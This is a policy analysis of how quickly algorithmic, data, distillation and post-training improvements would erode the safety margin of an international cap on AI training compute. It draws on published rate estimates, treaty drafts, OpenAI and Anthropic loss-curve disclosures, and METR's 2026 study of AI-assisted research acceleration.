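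Most discussion of the paper uses the figures above, which come from its first version. A later revision lowers the total gain for 2012–2023 to 3,360-fold, which is 2.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 3.1 years. Under other assumptions, the revised total ranges from 485-fold, at which a tenfold margin would last 4.1 years, to 35,860-fold, at which it would last 2.4 years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

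The weakest step is extending the lines to large runs, because the slopes might change at larger scales. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the researchers had to extrapolate across at least five orders of magnitude.

Between the two measured points, each tenfold increase in compute raised the Transformer's advantage about 2.6-fold. If that continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would be about 13,000-fold. If each tenfold increase beyond the measured range raised it only 2.2-fold, the advantage would be about 4,500-fold. Spread over eleven years, this difference changes the time per tenfold gain only from 2.7 to 3.0 years. The conclusion that large models have gained more than small ones is also safer than any particular estimate of the total.

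Poor tuning of the LSTMs could have exaggerated the gap. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap or change its slope. Other researchers also disagree on whether designs differ in slope. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference in slope between the LSTM and another design of the same period, whereas Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper slope for the Transformer in speech models.

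We can't tell from the historical record whether the gains depend on growing training compute. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the slopes differ or change over time, and these predicted the left-out scores about as well as their preferred equation, which has fixed slopes. If the line became steeper while compute grew, past progress would look nearly the same as if each advance had saved equally at every scale, but future progress would differ between the two cases if compute were capped.

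Counting some of the missing savings would raise the estimated rate of progress. The assumed 2-fold saving from mixture-of-experts designs is probably too low. A commenter on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post about the paper from the researchers' laboratory, MIT FutureTech, estimates 3-fold to 6-fold from another experiment, depending on how much of the network is active at once. The commenter explains that these designs need much more text per active parameter, so comparing both designs on the same amount of text hides part of the benefit. Forethought cites one paper that puts the saving at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the saving grows with compute. Replacing 2-fold with 7-fold raises the 6,930-fold total to about 24,000-fold, or 2.5 years of progress per tenfold margin in compute.

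Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. That improvement can't have come from older methods becoming more valuable in larger runs, and Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely cause. The gains from better data might also grow or shrink with scale, since Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute. Nobody has published a curve relating post-training savings to scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably benefits from larger models, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the success.

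### What a cap would remove

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that governments would have less need to ban research on algorithms. It applies these conclusions to the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

The experiments support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The slow rate, 1.58 times a year, is for runs of 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The 6,930-fold saving compares old and new methods at one large scale, so it would have been the same if every leading run between 2012 and 2023 had used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and researchers had made the same discoveries. A developer working just under a high cap gets the full benefit of a method with a steeper scaling line as soon as someone discovers it.

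Fixing compute at a high level would have changed the timing of the saving. Most of it would have arrived in two jumps, with the Transformer in 2017 and the Chinchilla rule in 2022. In reality, the benefit of each spread over several years because runs kept growing. The remaining innovations in the calculation saved only 2.6-fold over eleven years, and at that rate a tenfold saving takes about 26 years. Including the researchers' rough figures for better data (3-fold) and better tokens (1.6-fold) shortens this to about ten years.

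So the average of roughly three years may be a poor guide to any single cap. A margin might last a decade if nobody finds another design that scales better, or disappear within months if somebody does. Two jumps in eleven years are too few to estimate how often they happen. One commenter on the MIT FutureTech post also pointed out that if two changes produced 91 percent of the progress, nobody knows how much a third would add.

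Gundlach and colleagues describe the same problem as a dependence on the reference method. They consider a sequence of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models that all use the same techniques. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, or tenfold in 4.7 years, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. For a cap, the right reference is the best method available when governments judge the danger level, because that method determines the size of the margin.

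Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws the stronger conclusion from these experiments that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. In his hypothetical example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models get bigger. The text-prediction study would count this as a tenfold algorithmic gain, about 39 percent a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

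Byrnes also says the Chinchilla correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

Byrnes estimates slow progress in core training methods but doesn't think progress elsewhere was negligible. Matching GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper in seven years, and he suggests that 6-fold came from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from running the hardware more efficiently, and 8-fold from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or tenfold every 4.4 years. Byrnes offers the split as a plausible guess and hasn't tested it, but the resulting rate falls within the range from the experiments with small models.

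### Davidson's correction

Davidson argues that the rates of algorithmic progress AI companies measure for themselves need only a small correction for scale dependence. He asks whether AI systems that improve their own software could set off an explosion in capabilities. Training compute would grow very little during such an explosion, so the same correction applies to a cap on training compute.

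In his invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods appear to be 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3 times, as efficient.

To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. Davidson supposes that the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so the saving is 2.5-fold. A tenfold margin lasts 1.9 years at the company's measured rate of 3.3 times a year, and 2.5 years at 2.5 times a year. The slower rate is the right one for a cap of 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a tenfold margin would shrink to 4-fold after a year, compared with 3-fold at the company's measured rate.

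The correction is small because the company compares its new methods with last year's, so only one year of growth in compute can inflate the result. A comparison with the LSTM includes all the growth since 2012. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, which would reduce the effect further. If compute triples each year, it grows only about 1.4-fold in four months.

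Davidson has heard rumours of gains of 10 times a year and guesses that companies calculate them this way. Correcting for this in the same proportion as in his example would reduce the gains to about 5.8 times a year, so a tenfold margin would last 1.3 years instead of one. Only the companies can check this, and Davidson asks them to publish the results of training new methods at the previous year's scale.

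Davidson and Byrnes disagree less than they appear to. Byrnes criticises a trend that starts with the designs of the 2010s, and his objection applies much less to a comparison between two consecutive years. Davidson's argument, however, applies only to rates that companies measured against recent methods. Outside researchers rarely have such measurements, so most published rates could need a larger correction than Davidson's.

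### Compute for research

A cap could also slow algorithmic progress by making new methods harder to find. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company that can't run large tests may waste time on such ideas. It may also reject good ones, because a method that improves faster with compute can look unimpressive in a small run, or even worse than the method it would replace.

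Forethought argues that larger training runs make good methods easier to recognise. At 10^15 FLOP, a bad implementation could erase the Transformer's 6-fold advantage, but at 2026 scale even a very poor Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Forethought therefore doubts proposals for governments to try to hold back research on algorithms while training runs keep growing, since the larger runs would keep exposing new methods.

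Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, researchers could no longer test methods above that level. A method that helps only above the cap is no use to a developer who must stay below it, so losing these tests protects the margin only where a larger test would have revealed a method that also helps in permitted runs.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations. About half would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. If those innovations had produced half of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, the eight-month halving time would have become 16 months, and a tenfold margin would have lasted 4.4 years instead of 2.2. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is thousands of times higher, so the slowdown should be much smaller. But the list counts every innovation equally. If one or two produce most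 of the compute savings, as in the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, the result depends on whether those few were among the half possible with GPT-2's compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute a much larger role. In their model, companies use compute for research that improves algorithms, and the rate of progress is proportional to the growth rate of that compute. If the exponential growth rate of research compute halved, algorithmic progress would slow from their estimate of 3 times a year to about 1.7 times, and a tenfold margin would last 4.2 years instead of 2.1. If research compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too. They had little direct evidence for this, because compute and capabilities both grew steadily over the years they studied.

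A limit on the size of one training run doesn't limit the total compute available for research. A company could keep buying chips and use them for thousands of experiments below 10^25 FLOP. Even if the model is right, progress would then slow little or not at all. To slow progress in this way, an agreement would also have to restrict the number of chips or the total compute that companies use for experiments.

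## Which improvements use up a margin

A developer under a cap can use any improvement that makes a permitted run more capable, from a better optimizer to text written by a stronger model. Most researchers have measured only some of these improvements, and their estimates differ partly because they measured different ones. For example, the NanoGPT speedrun keeps the data fixed, and the text-prediction study by Ho and colleagues leaves out post-training.

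An improvement uses up a cap's margin if it lets a developer reach the dangerous capability with fewer of the operations that the cap counts. Better training methods do this, but so do better data, copying stronger models and better post-training. A tenfold margin would last almost nine years if the only improvement came from core training methods, at the estimated rate of about 1.3 times a year.

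### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI, knows of no better argument for this view.

Millidge notes that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, though the two have almost the same design. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Developers used to train mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Now they process the text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay experts to write problems and solutions. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

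Millidge argues from experience and doesn't offer a measurement. Surge AI's revenue shows that developers think data is worth buying, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge suggested testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han later ran much the same experiment on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and found that data gave a 12.0-fold saving and recipes a 3.7-fold one.

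Ho doubts that data explains everything, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (text generated by other models) still find very fast progress. The text-prediction study attributed more of the gain it measured to learning from less data than to using fewer parameters, but that split is too uncertain to settle the question.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem to contradict Millidge more directly, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain they found. But they measured how well models predict text, and data chosen for a task such as mathematics may barely improve that. Data could therefore raise benchmark scores a great deal even if it contributed little to the gain they measured.

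A cap is meant to limit what models can do, so benchmark scores are the better guide here, provided they test something close to the dangerous capability. Data that helps with one task may not help with another. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. They suspect that little of this material helps with the fairly easy multiple-choice questions they used. The compute needed for a dangerous capability could therefore fall slowly for years, then quickly once somebody collects data that teaches it.

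Progress from filtering could also run out. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Synthetic data might get around this limit, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and took about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. That is roughly a 33-fold saving, more than enough to use up a tenfold margin in one step. Matching BERT's capabilities exactly would save less, because the last 3 percent might take much more training.

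These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If we include BERT's own training, DistilBERT took 103 percent of BERT's compute and saved nothing. If we split the teacher's compute evenly among ten students, each would account for 13 percent of BERT's compute, a saving of about 7.7-fold.

Whether to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total depends on whether the teacher already exists. If it does, a new developer can use its outputs without repeating the training. If it doesn't, somebody has to train it first, which may exceed the cap. Epoch AI gives the example of a world in which nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation would reduce the compute needed to match the best models in that world, but it wouldn't let a 10^25 FLOP run surpass them.

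The Rosetta Stone paper leaves distilled models out of the estimates in its main analysis. Scher objects to this in the MIRI post on catch-up progress, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, so a measure of how fast others catch up should include the benefit. Scher allows for exceptions because a company can restrict access to its models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

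If a cap were signed in the next few years, many models above it would already exist and could be used as teachers, generating training examples for smaller models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft treaty defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which appears to exclude the computation used to generate a teacher's examples. Inspectors could still refuse a run above 10^22 FLOP that used a stronger model's outputs, because they would see the data and could allow only approved techniques, but smaller runs would need no approval.

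### Post-training

No public estimate captures post-training well, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. The Rosetta Stone and MIRI estimates use the scores of finished models, which reflect some of the gains from post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining. The estimates therefore include those gains without all the compute used to produce them.

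The error is small if post-training takes little compute. Scher guesses that it took less than a tenth of the pretraining compute for the vast majority of models in the MIRI data, though it took a lot for Grok 4. Suppose a new model needs a sixteenth of the pretraining compute that an equally capable model needed a year earlier, and its developer uses another tenth of that amount for post-training. If the older model had no post-training, total compute falls 14.5-fold instead of 16-fold, and a tenfold margin lasts 0.86 years instead of 0.83. If post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, total compute falls only 8-fold and the margin lasts 1.1 years.

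The error may be growing. According to a 2025 Epoch AI article listed in *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Estimates that cover only pretraining have the opposite problem, because they leave out the gains from post-training as well as the compute it uses. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3 times a year, without giving its reasoning. If pretraining also improves 3 times a year and the two gains multiply, total progress would be 9 times a year, and a tenfold margin would last just over one year instead of 2.1. This is rough, since the gains might overlap, but it is close to Ho's best guess of 10 times a year.

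Progress in post-training may also come in jumps. Ho's review includes a rough 2023 estimate by Davidson and others that single techniques usually gave as much benefit as 5 to 30 times the training compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, one such technique would use up 70 percent of a tenfold margin at the low end and all of it at the high end.

A cap also has to deal with further training of existing models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its chips, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, or less than 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10^26. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including for models that predate the agreement. This would stop a large effort to improve a 10^26 FLOP model, but a developer could still spend a thousandth of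 the model's original training compute on it.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model can also do more without extra training if it has longer to work on a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

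Thirty million tokens is a lot of text, but generating it takes very little computation compared with a training run. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to generate a token. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, 30 million tokens take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Counting this toward a compute cap would make almost no difference.

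Governments could therefore overestimate their margin from the start. Suppose their advisers test models with small token budgets and conclude that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. With a larger token budget, a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP might already be dangerous, so a cap at 10^25 would have a margin of three instead of ten. AISI found that tests with larger budgets show faster progress as well as greater capabilities, so testing with small budgets could also lead governments to underestimate how fast the margin shrinks.

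Scher and Shah disagree about how much the cost of running models matters. Scher thinks it matters little for catastrophic risk, and cites a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24 to develop with language models. Shah agrees that the tasks models can do today are cheap, but expects costs to matter for harder tasks at the limit of what is economically useful. How much cost matters probably depends on who the cap is meant to stop, since a government could easily pay for a million-dollar attack but a small criminal group might not be able to.

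Barnett suggests that if dangerous reasoning takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters of chips, which inspectors would already be monitoring. A treaty that monitors chips would then provide some protection even if longer reasoning had used up the margin in training compute, while a law that only limits training runs would not.

### Preventing a first model or preventing copies

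A government might set a cap to prevent anyone from building the first dangerous model. In that case, improvements at the frontier use up the margin. If one company or country already has such a model, the government may instead want to stop others from training their own. The faster catch-up rate then applies, because the existing model can help others match it.

Scher gives two reasons why catching up could be faster. The existing model can produce training data for smaller ones, and its success proves the goal is achievable, which encourages competitors even if they don't learn how its developer did it. On the other hand, if extra compute brings little benefit at the frontier, better methods may be especially valuable there, though Scher doesn't know how strong this effect is.

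A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years if frontier progress is 3 times a year, and 0.83 years if catch-up progress is 16 times a year, the median in the MIRI analysis. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP takes effect on 1 January 2027 and danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the margin runs out in early February 2029 at the frontier rate, or at the end of October 2027 at the catch-up rate.

The slower rate, 3 times a year, is not well suited to the frontier. Nobody can directly observe how capable a model would have been if developers had used old methods with far more compute, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs. The rate also leaves out post-training. A tenfold margin therefore probably lasts less than 2.1 years, unless the cap itself slows research. At Ho's best guess for the rate across all stages of training, it would last one year.

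The dates in this example also assume that a government knows which situation it faces. Large training runs already use around 10^26 FLOP. If danger begins there, dangerous models probably exist when the cap takes effect, and October 2027 is the more realistic date. If danger begins at 10^27, nobody may have a dangerous model yet. A cap of 10^25 would then have a hundredfold margin, which lasts 4.2 years at a threefold improvement per year. Existing models could help developers reach the 10^26 level sooner, but distillation alone wouldn't take them beyond it.

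A cap protects much less once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who steals the model can use it without training anything, and its owner may be unable to prove to other governments that every copy is gone.

### The rates in published proposals

Proposals have mostly used the slower rate. Scher and Thiergart assumed progress of 3 times a year in their example of a training run that shrinks from 10,000 chips to about 1,000 in two years. At the catch-up rate of 16 times a year, the run would need 39 chips after the same two years.

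The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also uses a rate of 3 times a year. They point out that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous run would fall at the same rate. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 3 times a year, one H100 could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years. At 16 times a year, it would take one year.

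Scher changed this estimate soon after the draft appeared in November 2025. The MIRI post, published in December, puts catch-up progress at 20 times a year. In the comments, Scher wrote that believing the earlier figure of 3 times a year had been a mistake, because it came only from pretraining.

| Yearly efficiency factor | Years per tenfold | Chips needed after two years for a run that took 10,000 | Cap needed after three years to match 10^24 FLOP at signing |
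|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1,100 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 39 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 25 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The last column matters because the treaty would provide for a review conference every three years, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Even at the slowest rate in the table, a tenfold margin would be used up before the first conference. The limits would not fall automatically, but the treaty's technical body could lower them sooner. The body would test new models, including those trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to see how much permitted runs had improved.

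*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar plan, in which an expert panel meets regularly to revise the limit, based partly on tests of models. The white paper also calls for a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the compute thresholds in four proposals. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, 10^24 FLOP, another proposal uses 10^25, and two use 10^27. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and the highest equals 6.3 years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year, or 2.5 years at 16 times a year.

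Unlike a fixed schedule, tests can detect a sudden jump in efficiency. But under the treaty draft, the limit stays where it is if the United States and China disagree about the results. If a schedule instead cut the limit to a third of its level every year unless both governments agreed to stop, the limit would keep falling during a disagreement. Those cuts would still be too slow if efficiency rose 16-fold a year, so the technical body would need the power to make larger ones.

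Barnett argues that governments would also need some restrictions on research, like those in the treaty draft, to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

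## Whether the measured rates still hold in 2026

Almost all the rates above come from models released before 2026. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements that AI companies usually keep secret, and METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic. This evidence makes it likely that progress sped up in 2026, at least at one leading company. It is harder to say how much sooner a margin would run out, because a company can improve its models with better methods or bigger training runs, and only better methods use up a margin.

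### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards.

The number is the log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-4 scores about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 40 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scores 0.761, or 47 percent. The test text is a fixed sample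 of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss of 0.732.

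The contrast is so sharp partly because the earlier line is almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year.

### From loss to compute

If the loss fell seven times as fast because methods improved seven times as fast, a tenfold margin would last less than four months instead of 2.2 years. But OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model took, so Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

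The simple scaling curve from earlier, L − E = a / C^α, shows what is missing. To lower the loss from L1 to L2 with unchanged methods, a developer has to multiply training compute by

((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/α).

Dividing this by the actual growth in compute gives the efficiency gain, as in Davidson's example. AI companies can do this calculation because they know the size of their own training runs and have measured their own curves, but outsiders don't have either piece of information.

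Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year, which matches OpenAI's recent pace, and that E is 0.4. The values of E, α and compute growth here are invented:

| Steepness of the curve (α) | Growth in training compute | Yearly efficiency factor (g) | Years per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 42 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 5-fold | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | none | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 5-fold | 1.3 | 8.8 |

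All four rows describe the same fall in loss. A steady fall in loss doesn't mean steady progress, because each step gets harder as the loss approaches E. With α at 0.2 and unchanged methods, the first fall of 0.156 takes 6.5 times as much compute, and the next fall of the same size multiplies that by about 20.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained bigger models, which would not use up any of a compute margin. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) adds a backlog of research to this explanation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the delayed improvements and then use its spare compute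 for larger runs. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

Unlike faster research in 2026, this account can explain the long flat stretch. But the backlog alone probably isn't enough to explain the drop. Two years of progress at 0.022 a year would lower the loss by 0.044, while METR's line falls by about 0.12 between February and November. Either OpenAI's researchers had made much more progress than its released models showed, or larger runs caused much of the drop.

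A backlog also matters less for a future cap than its size suggests. If governments choose a cap in 2027, their estimate of the dangerous level of compute will already reflect the methods that arrived in 2026. The margin would then shrink only as fast as researchers find further improvements, which might be the old rate.

AI help with research would be more worrying because it could continue. We can't determine from OpenAI's loss figures how much it contributed. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects that another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, but that is consistent with either explanation.

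The change could also be partly a measurement artefact, a concern Toby Ord has raised about the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. The way the models split text into tokens also changed with GPT-4o in 2024, and the chart may not be corrected for this. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, for example, there would be fewer of them and each would be harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal only 0.861 on the old scale. An error like this would hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 itself.

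### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's figures are a partial check, since a flaw in OpenAI's test wouldn't affect them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. The trends in the two companies' losses are comparable, but the losses themselves are not, because a loss depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens.

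机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Anthropic's loss values. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, about 0.043 a year. The later decline was 2.4 times as fast, a much smaller change than at OpenAI.

About half of that fall came from the unreleased model. The best released one, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. These comparisons are rough because they mix models of different sizes, but they suggest that pretraining improved at both companies and that sevenfold is a poor estimate of how much faster the whole industry is moving.

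Pretraining loss also misses everything that happens in post-training. The same news report gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
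| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely moved, because the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was much less capable. So OpenAI kept making progress during the flat part of its curve, and the steep part need not mean that overall progress became seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

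### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that a model's loss is now a much better guide to what it can do than its total training compute. Kaplan says this is why most Claude models of 2026 needed less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people tend to overestimate the compute used for the company's models and that many took far less than 10^26 FLOP.

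Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, while doing its internal research as fast as it likes. Compute would still matter a great deal, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need it.

This is a problem for any government that sets a cap using outside estimates of compute. Suppose its advisers judge a model to be dangerous, believe it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and recommend a cap of 3 × 10^25. If the model really took 6 × 10^25, the margin is twofold instead of tenfold. At the middle rate of 2.8 times a year, the margin would last eight months instead of 2.2 years. Inspectors can count the operations in future runs, but that doesn't help unless companies also disclose how much compute past runs used.

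Wrong compute figures can also distort measured rates. If outsiders overestimate the compute of old and new models by the same factor, the rate stays the same, but if they overestimate it more for the new ones, progress looks too slow. In the Rosetta Stone calculation, a fivefold overestimate for only the newest models would hide 0.27 units of capability, or about eleven months of progress at that paper's rate. That paper doesn't cover the 2026 models, and the disclosure's "most" and "less than" are too vague to yield a new estimate. Still, the disclosure is a reason to give the slower estimates somewhat less weight for recent years.

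California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers have extra safety duties. 机器之心 comments that the gap in such rules will grow quickly if leading models keep falling below that threshold. Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education group DAIR.AI, welcomed Anthropic's openness but warned that the loss figures leave out the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning.

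Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss stays effective as pretraining methods improve, because a more efficient run reaches it with less compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus and speaking personally, who prefers loss to compute alone for this reason.

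Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse and lose almost no revenue, because customers don't pay for a low loss. If a limit held back only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Post-training would therefore use up the margin under a loss limit much as it does under a compute cap.

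### The pace of research at Anthropic

In its other study, METR looked at capabilities directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

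Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. This makes the study more useful for a compute cap than either loss curve. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

However, the estimate is sensitive to method and data. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

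Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, progress in methods must have sped up by more than total progress, because methods are only one part of effective compute, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal commentary on the study. Suppose methods and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Cotra guesses that progress in methods sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. If algorithmic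 progress already made up most of the total, as Kaplan says, the factor is closer to two.

### One speed-up or a series

A comment on METR's study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of short comments begun in 2024, compares Anthropic's speed-up with an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. A graph of the best models could still suggest that progress keeps accelerating, because OpenAI led the field after the first change and Anthropic led after the second.

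On this view, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents were too weak then. Epoch AI's data support the first part of this explanation. The best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

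METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together also fits this account. The pretraining losses fit it less well, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and so can't explain why Anthropic's base models also improved. Bigger runs or better pretraining must account for that improvement, even if reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in benchmark scores.

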